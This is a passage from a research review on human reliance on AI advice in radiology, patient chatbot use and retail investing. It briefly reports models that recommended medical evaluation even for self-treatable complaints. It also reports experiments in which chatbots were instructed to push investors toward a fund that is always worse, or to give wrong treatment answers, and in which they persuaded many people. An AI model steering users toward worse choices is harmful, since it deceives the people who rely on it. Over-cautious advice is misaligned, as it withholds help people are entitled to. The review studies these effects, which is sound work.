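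Seeing the AI's predictions did not measurably improve radiologists' accuracy on average. With only the X-ray, their estimates differed from the reference diagnosis by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Adding clinical history reduced this difference by 0.9 points, a small but statistically significant improvement. Adding AI predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The predictions did influence the radiologists, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Reading with AI also took 4% longer.

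Radiologists moved towards a more accurate adviser without becoming more accurate themselves, because losses on some cases cancelled gains on others. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but got worse when it gave a middling probability. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure on their own, and less accurate when they had been confident, usually correctly, that a finding was absent.

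The losses are the more informative result, because too little reliance cannot by itself explain why these radiologists did worse with the AI than without it. A radiologist who knew exactly how much each prediction was worth would disregard the worthless ones, so on average the AI would never make her performance worse.

### A model of how radiologists update

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the AI's prediction with her own reading. The model uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 20% is therefore odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. In words, their formula is:

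log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds before she sees the AI's prediction. "Evidence from the AI" is the ratio of how often the AI gives this score to patients who have the finding to how often it gives it to patients who do not. A ratio above 1 should raise her estimate, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. The weight she puts on the AI is b, and the weight she puts on her own reading is d. If both are 1 and she has the right ratio, the formula is Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect.

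It is hard for a radiologist to judge how much an AI's score should change her assessment, because she and the AI look at the same image. A shadow that worries her will usually raise the AI's score too, so if she treats that score as an independent second opinion, she counts the shadow twice. To work out what the AI adds, she would have to compare its scores only among patients whose X-rays look equally worrying to her. Agarwal and colleagues call ignoring the overlap between the two readings "signal dependence neglect."

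A made-up example shows how the two errors differ. Suppose 15% of all patients have a certain finding. For one patient, a radiologist puts the chance at 20% and the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's score is a warning sign because it is far above the 15% rate across all patients. It multiplies the odds by 3.78, the odds for 40% (0.667) divided by the odds for 15% (0.176).

But suppose that among patients whose X-rays worry the radiologist this much, those who have the finding usually get AI scores well above 40%. A score of 40% is then mildly reassuring. If the true chance given both readings is 10%, the AI's score should multiply her odds by 0.44, which is the odds for 10% (0.111) divided by her own odds (0.25).

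The table shows her final estimate if she starts from 20% and gives her own reading full weight (d = 1). "Too little weight" means b = 0.26. A weight on a logarithm becomes an exponent when the formula is written in plain odds.

| How she uses the AI's score | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, allowing for the overlap (correct) | 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11 | 10% |
| Too little weight, allowing for the overlap | 0.44^0.26 × 0.25 = 0.20 | 17% |
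| Full weight, ignoring the overlap | 3.78 × 0.25 = 0.94 | 49% |
| Too little weight, ignoring the overlap | 3.78^0.26 × 0.25 = 0.35 | 26% |

Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but does no harm. The radiologist moves from 20% towards the right answer but stops short, at 17%. If that small move changes her decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. But ignoring the overlap can move her estimate away from the truth, leaving her worse off than if she had never seen the AI's score.

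In the example, giving the AI too little weight reduces her error, because she ends at 26% instead of 49%. A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could therefore make their judgment worse in cases like this one.

### What the estimates show

When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to their data, they found both errors. The model fitted best, by a wide margin, when it assumed that radiologists ignore the overlap. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes and less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

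The data also show radiologists moving the wrong way. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers then sorted all readings by what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

| Expected result of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the reference diagnosis |
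|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel, which matches the missing average gain.

One rival explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for a missed finding and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues reject this explanation because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

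The model's proof that giving the AI's reading too little weight is harmless requires d to be exactly 1. When d is 0.88, a radiologist also discounts her own reading slightly once she sees the AI's, which can occasionally hurt her decisions. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

The participants were also new to this AI, and doctors may rely on a system more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that radiologists in one hospital system at first rejected 30% of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

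### Dividing cases between AI and radiologists

If radiologists are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI should decide at each AI score for airspace opacity.

When the AI is confident that the finding is absent, its predictions help radiologists, but the AI alone is more accurate. Adding a radiologist who sees its score raises the cost and introduces some error. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists outperform it, but they do better without seeing its score. At almost every score, therefore, either the AI or the radiologist does better alone than the two do together. Showing radiologists the predictions does not save time either.

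The best division of cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of missing a finding. The researchers priced a radiologist's reading at $10. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to 51%, and read most of these without AI. If radiologists updated their judgments correctly in response to the AI's predictions, the AI should instead decide the clear cases, and radiologists should use its predictions in the rest.

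This proposal is calculated from the experiment's results, but the experiment did not test it. It treats one finding at a time, whereas a real X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they received only the ones that were hard for the AI. Most approved medical AI supports a doctor's decision rather than making it, so hospitals could not simply adopt the proposal.

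### Expert opinion as the reference

The experiment counts an answer as right if it matches the opinion of five experts. If those experts share some of the AI's mistakes, a radiologist who correctly rejects the AI's prediction will look as if she relied on it too little. The same objection applies to the claim that the AI beat most radiologists.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that no better standard is available. Many chest findings have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only in imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the disease, so the results would cover an unrepresentative group. The researchers also argue that patients would usually benefit if diagnoses came closer to the shared view of several experienced specialists, and they then repeated their analysis with other standards.

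| Reference diagnosis | Radiologists the AI outperformed | Change in radiologists' average error when they saw AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts, average above 50% | 78% | +0.3 points |
| Five experts, average above 30% | 78% | −0.1 points |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 points |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 points |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 points |

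The finding that AI predictions did not help on average is robust. A further check that used the experts' average probability, without converting it to a yes or no, found a gain of only 0.6 points. But the AI's superiority depends on the reference standard. It outperformed fewer than half of the radiologists when the other participants' readings were the standard. That standard probably makes the radiologists look more accurate than they are, since any mistake that most of them share counts as correct. The AI's rank also varies by condition, from better than 89% of radiologists at spotting a partly collapsed lung to better than 42% at spotting fluid in the lung tissue.

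AI advice can be useful even when the AI is no better than the person it advises. With the other participants as the reference, the formula that combined AI and radiologist still outperformed 63% to 65% of radiologists, a much larger share than the AI outperformed alone. The objection therefore weakens the case for letting the AI decide by itself more than it weakens the claim that radiologists underuse good advice.

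### Which radiologists gain

AI can affect individual radiologists very differently even when its average effect is zero. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. A hospital that could identify them in advance could give AI predictions only to them.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for traits that predict which radiologists gain from AI, studying 140 of the participants across 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would gain, and neither did skill, measured by how well radiologists read without AI.

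When Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each. Using the same cases can exaggerate the gain because a radiologist who happens to read her unaided cases badly will look unskilled, then seem to improve a great deal with AI when her luck returns to normal. Smaller studies that report large benefits for weak performers may have made this mistake.

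Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found more of a pattern in the data from all 227 radiologists by also measuring calibration, which is how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Accuracy one standard deviation lower went with a gain from AI that was 0.69 percentage points larger among radiologists with similar calibration, and calibration one standard deviation better went with a gain 0.49 points larger among those with similar accuracy. These differences are sizeable next to the average gain of 0.52 points on Martin's yes-or-no measure across 15 findings. But neither pattern was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used.

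The AI's accuracy predicted whether its help reduced errors better than any trait of the radiologists did. Radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but rose by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Such large misses were very rare, with 371 of the assessments analysed in this group compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group. Radiologists can give an AI too little weight in general and still make serious mistakes by following it, so the same data also support the opposing view that wrong advice misleads doctors.

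### Distrust of AI or overconfidence

A person may give advice too little weight because she doubts the adviser or because she overrates her own judgment. These causes need different remedies, since evidence that the AI is accurate will do little for someone who is overconfident.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two causes in an online fact-checking experiment. Members of the American public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned money for accuracy. The advice was GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

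In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability that each statement was true and got 73.5% right, while the AI alone would have got 73.3%. As with the radiologists, the similar averages hid large differences. People would have done better to follow the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, but when it was 50%, no better than a coin toss, they got 62% right.

Participants were clearly overconfident, as 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. In a second stage with new participants, the researchers compared answers given with and without AI advice to estimate how much weight people gave their own judgment and the AI's. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting distrust of the AI and 2.2 for perfect updating.

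Radiologists and lay people both favour their own judgment over AI advice, but seem to do so for different reasons. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky applied the same simple formula to both groups, lay fact-checkers put a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on themselves, while radiologists put 0.26 on the AI and 0.87 on themselves. The lay people mainly overrated themselves, whereas the radiologists mainly underrated the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, though their experiment could not test this explanation.

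The second stage also tested dividing cases in practice, with the AI deciding the statements it was confident about and people deciding the rest. Accuracy was almost the same whether people saw the AI's probability for their statements (74.9%) or not (74.7%). But when people had to decide every statement, seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. AI assistance may therefore be worthwhile where the law or hospital policy requires a human decision in every case, even if people use the advice poorly.

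Ignoring AI advice leads to more avoidable errors as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that people should now decide only 14% of statements, and that their involvement would add just 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The quality of the reference answers also matters more as AI improves. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

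### Trials of doctors with GPT-4

The best-known evidence that doctors fail to benefit from a capable LLM is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which in late 2023 gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Scorers, who did not know which group each physician was in, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

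The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Many readers took this to mean that the doctors had ignored advice from a model that was better at diagnosis than they were.

The trial does not establish that doctors relied on GPT-4 too little, because Goh and colleagues did not measure how often the doctors received right advice. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it each case in full, with instructions they had refined over several rounds. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and more than half had never used such a model or used one less than once a month, so some may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. Sánchez notes that the proposed explanations, including bad prompting and the dismissal of correct suggestions, all remain untested.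 The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it rewarded answers that spelled out the evidence, and a model can write these faster than a doctor with an hour for six cases.

Later trials suggest the result depends on the task and on how doctors use the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports on 92 physicians who answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, compares the two trials and lists the tasks, the information available, the scoring and how doctors interacted with the model as possible reasons for the different results.

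*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, examined whether the way doctors interacted with AI was at fault. Its researchers built a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to work through a diagnosis with the doctor, so that success would depend less on the doctor's skill at prompting. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations, where an assistant offered diagnoses without any prompting, doctors did diagnose better with AI than without it. Doctors may therefore underuse an AI's knowledge because they have trouble drawing it out, and urging them to trust AI more would not solve that problem.

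## How patients use medical advice from chatbots

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to draw the right advice out of it, a difficulty that may also have held back the doctors in the GPT-4 trials. They must decide which symptoms to mention without knowing which ones matter, and then judge the reply without the training to check it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

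As in the GPT-4 trials, a wrong final answer is not evidence of under-reliance unless the chatbot actually gave the right advice.

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night at the cinema. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. Participants chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted a participant's conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

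The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and it named one in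 a little under half of cases.

People in the control group could look things up, so comparing them with the chatbot users shows what people gave up by using a chatbot instead of their usual sources. Even so, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models suggested, so the loss can be divided into two stages.

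| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Under-reliance does not explain this drop of 26 percentage points, because the participants never received the right suggestion. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models named one in conversation. In at least half of the conversations in which the model named a relevant condition, the participant's answer did not include one.

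To see what caused the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

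The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single word barely related to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In the most extreme case, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign that a person without medical training could easily leave out.

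The second loss is under-reliance in the looser sense, because participants received correct advice and did not use it. Under-reliance in the strict sense can't be measured here because participants did not record a judgment before consulting the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants listed an average of 1.33. People who shorten a list without knowing which items are right will drop some of the right ones by chance, so not every participant who left out a correct suggestion had necessarily considered and rejected it. Participants' final lists were 38.7% correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

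The same scoring rule inflates the models' scores, since a longer list has more chances to include a correct condition. Scores for the choice of response do not have this problem, and on that measure the gap between models and people was much smaller, at about 12 points or a little more. But the researchers did not report which response the models recommended during the conversations, so it is unknown how much of that gap is under-reliance.

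Testing with simulated patients instead of real participants would have hidden much of the problem. When the researchers had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results in each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

### What lay readers say they would do

An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), suggests that lay people accept AI advice too readily. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, a much older LLM, answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. The researchers then selected 30 answers by doctors, 30 AI answers of high accuracy and 30 of low accuracy. In the experiment most relevant to reliance, 96 members of the public each rated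 ten answers without knowing their source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers were almost as willing to follow the AI's poor answers as its good ones, and the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. This willingness to follow poor answers would be dangerous if people acted on it.

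However, the "low accuracy" group included some answers that no physician had called inaccurate. The physicians could rate an answer's accuracy as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with three maybes and one yes was placed in the low group. Rating the AI's answers as highly as the doctors' was also not necessarily a mistake. Six other physicians assessed the full set of answers without knowing their source and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two.

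The participants were also not ill. They imagined being the patient who had asked the question, then read one reply and reported what they would probably do. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that the participants lacked a patient's knowledge of the condition and emotional stake in the answer. A rating of 3.85 out of 5 measures a stated intention, and people who say they would follow advice may still ask a relative, search the internet or wait to see whether they feel better.

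### From intentions to behaviour

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that studies of symptom assessment mostly measured what people intended to do, not whether they followed advice or sought care. Findings on intentions also conflict. In experiments the review covered, people were less inclined to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician, whereas readers in Shekar's study, who did not know the source, slightly preferred the AI's answers.

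*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 crowd workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of these 63 said they had followed the advice, and 19% said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The survey relied on memory and covered few chatbot users. It also could not show whether the advice was right, so it cannot distinguish sensible caution from under-reliance.

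Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, studied how people respond to wrong advice. They gave 261 people a search engine and one yes-or-no question about a treatment, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Some saw only ordinary search results. Others also saw an AI-generated summary at the top of the page, and the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer when people searched for a direct answer to the question. Of the people with ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those with the AI summary, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups were about equally confident.

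This is over-reliance in behaviour, and the comparison group shows how much harm the wrong advice did. People who saw the summary were less likely to open any search result (64% versus 85%), and across the whole study, those who opened none were right less often. But the participants had little at stake, few knew much about the topics, and they were answering questions about treatments rather than taking them.

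Lay people can also benefit from good advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 600 people in Germany without professional medical training. Each participant read a real patient's description of their symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

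With Ada's advice, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the same 27 cases (70%) in earlier testing, so participants got roughly two-thirds of the improvement they would have gained by always following it. With ChatGPT's advice, accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Participants may have ignored good advice, or there may have been little good advice to follow. A systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that LLMs alone chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and lay people in 47% to 62%. LLMs therefore have a much smaller advantage over patients in choosing where to seek care than the Oxford figures for naming conditions suggest.

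### Whether newer chatbots have narrowed the gap

The models in the Oxford study are more than two years old, and current ones have far more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether the people using them would also do better. No published experiment appears to have repeated their comparison of model, user and control group with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the overall gap has narrowed.

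The evidence is better on the first part of the loss, where patients leave out symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, a study led by Google researchers, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit app users discuss their own symptoms with one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept the conversation going to gather more information, in most cases by interviewing the user about the symptoms. The researchers checked the chatbots' suggestions against the diagnoses that some participants later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four chatbots that gathered more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

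A chatbot can therefore recover some of what patients would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's diagnoses, not what patients concluded or did. They counted the AI as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top five. A patient given five possibilities still has to choose among them, and the Oxford participants lost the most at that stage.

Recent tests of models without users show that the quality of their advice is mixed. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six leading models recommended an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of cases. They did worse when given only symptoms, which are often all a patient at home can supply, and worse still when they answered those cases in free text (72.6%). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health,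 OpenAI's consumer product, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. By contrast, most models in a test reported in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* recommended a medical evaluation even for complaints that people could treat themselves, so a patient who ignores that advice and stays at home with a cold is not under-relying on AI.

### Why lay people make both errors

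Shekar's readers were willing to follow poor answers, and the Oxford participants failed to use good ones. Both results could occur if lay people have little basis for judging the content of medical advice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tested newer chatbots, offers some support for this. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but ten lay people rated all three about equally well. The lay readers also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians rated them more accurate and complete. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few raters.

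Which error people make may depend on the form of the advice. The readers in Shekar's study and the searchers in Bink's saw one finished answer and tended to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The Oxford participants had to pick from several suggestions, most of them wrong, and often missed the right one. *CARE-Bench* describes some chatbot replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so a patient could follow part of the advice and still do the wrong thing.

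If this explanation is right, chatbots that gave one clear recommendation would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and patients would benefit only if the recommendation were usually correct. None of these studies tested the explanation by varying both the form and the accuracy of the advice.

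## Savers and investors: evidence of too much reliance and of too little

People who ask a chatbot about an illness often learn later whether it was right. Investment outcomes are a poor guide to whether advice was good, because luck can make a sensible choice lose money or a reckless one profit. To measure over-reliance among savers, researchers need a choice whose right answer does not depend on luck.

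*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that savers rely on AI too much. Its experiment used a choice between two funds, one of which pays less than the other however the market moves. The evidence that savers rely on AI too little comes mainly from studies in which bank customers and investors gave AI less weight than they gave human advisers. Many people could make either mistake. In a 2026 poll of 836 British retail investors that Greubel and colleagues cite, 54% had used AI to get information about investments, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

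### Why one fund is always worse

Greubel and colleagues ran their experiment online in April and May 2026. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 played investors, and the rest played advisers or stood in for a bank. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. Investors decided once, for all six periods, how many units to put into a fictional share index each period, with a minimum of 15. The remaining units went into a savings account that paid no interest. Each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

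Investors saw the exact fees of two funds that tracked the index, here called A and B, only after fixing this amount. Fund A took 2 units from every contribution and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. Each fund was cheaper on one fee, so investors seemed to face a trade-off. The table shows what is left of one contribution after both fees, before any change in the index.

| Invested each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
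|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 | (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The index multiplies both funds' amounts by the same factor. If it doubles them, someone who invests 50 units gets 87.36 from fund A and 85.36 from fund B. If it halves them, the amounts are 21.84 and 21.34. Fund A pays more either way, so a cautious investor and a bold one should both choose it. The funds pay the same at an investment of about 66.7 units, so A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and B for anyone who invests 67 or more.

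### How far the chatbot moved people

Three hundred investors chose between two funds without advice. Another 600 first had to send at least one message to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The chatbot had the investment amount and both funds' fees, and the researchers had instructed it to promote one fund, picked at random. They gave it no arguments to use, and investors did not know about the instruction. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests, so the bad advice came from the instruction, not from a lack of ability.

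Another 600 investors used the same chatbot, but the researchers presented it as their bank's. They also told each investor that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. The remaining investors exchanged messages with a human adviser, either an ordinary participant (600 investors) or someone who reported working as a financial adviser (200 investors). The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they had to promote.

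Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The next table gives the share who did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Investors did not record a choice before the chat, but we can estimate how many changed their minds from the group without advice, 63.7% of whom chose correctly. If the chatbot never pushed anyone away from the fund it promoted, about 46% of those who would have chosen correctly alone switched to the worse fund (29.3 of 63.7), and about 65% of those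 who would have chosen wrongly switched to the better one. The 46% roughly corresponds to strict over-reliance, and is more than three times the rate among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists.

Investors also had trouble seeing that the advice was bad. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

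The results differ by how much people invested. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but 48.4% did after the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. Among those who invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, and 74.4% did when the chatbot promoted the better fund. The larger investors scored higher on financial literacy, and the University of Bayreuth's press release *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) concludes that biased AI can talk even capable investors out of good decisions.

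That reading may overstate how well the larger investors understood their choice. Without advice, 88% of them chose fund B, but so did 72% of the smaller investors, for whom it was the wrong choice. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people in both groups may have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, a rule that happens to be right for large amounts. The chatbot did overturn correct choices, but fewer of those choices may have been based on a correct calculation than it seems.

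Participants also had little reason to check the calculations. At the index's average growth, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units about 22 units, worth less than 6 pence, and nobody stood to lose more than about 9 pence on average. Someone choosing a fund for a pension has far more at stake and might be more careful. But earlier research that Greubel and colleagues review found that investors also buy needlessly expensive index funds with their own money, where small differences in fees compound for decades.

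### Disclosing the bank's interest

The differences between the neutral chatbot and the bank's were small and not statistically significant, whichever fund the chatbot promoted. Greubel and colleagues had expected investors to be warier of the bank's chatbot.

But the warning was vague. Investors learned that the bank might profit from their choice, but not how much it would earn or from which fund. Someone who suspects a bias without knowing its direction cannot correct for it. The experiment therefore shows that a general statement about a conflict of interest does little good, but not whether a specific one, such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund B", would work better. The EU's AI Act generally requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which would reveal even less. Greubel and colleagues propose that firms and regulators instead check the recommendations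 and block any product that is worse in every case than an available equivalent.

### Chatbots against human advisers

The bank's chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary participants. When both promoted the better fund, 9.9 percentage points more investors chose it after talking to the chatbot. When both promoted the worse fund, 13.6 points fewer investors resisted the chatbot. The gap with professional advisers was smaller: the two chatbot groups combined were more persuasive by 6.4 points when promoting the better fund and by 3.6 points when promoting the worse one. Neither of these differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, and only 200 investors talked to a professional.

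The researchers analysed the conversations to find out why the chatbot was more persuasive. Investors sent about as many messages to the chatbot as to human advisers, most often one. The chatbot mentioned fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%, but such differences in content explained little of the gap. An overall persuasiveness score explained more of it. On a scale from 1 to 9, the chatbot's side of the conversation averaged 6.22 and the human advisers' side 4.73. GPT-5 mini assigned these scores and had also written the chatbot's messages. The researchers repeated the scoring with another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and got similar results.

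*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) also reports a preference for AI advice. Across three experiments, 1,176 participants with money at stake received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Those who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often and were more satisfied, but the preference weakened when participants saw interim results of their investments. When participants could choose an adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle attributes this choice to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

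People who follow ChatGPT more often than they follow a professional are over-relying on it only if its advice deserves less weight than the professional's. Merkle's experiments are therefore better evidence that people are not generally averse to AI than that they rely on it too much.

Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review study in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident than those who discussed the question with peers, and their forecasts were less accurate. Because the study covered only one share over one month, a single fall in the price could make every optimistic forecast look wrong, so the optimism and overconfidence are more informative than the accuracy.

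### Earlier resistance to robo-advisers

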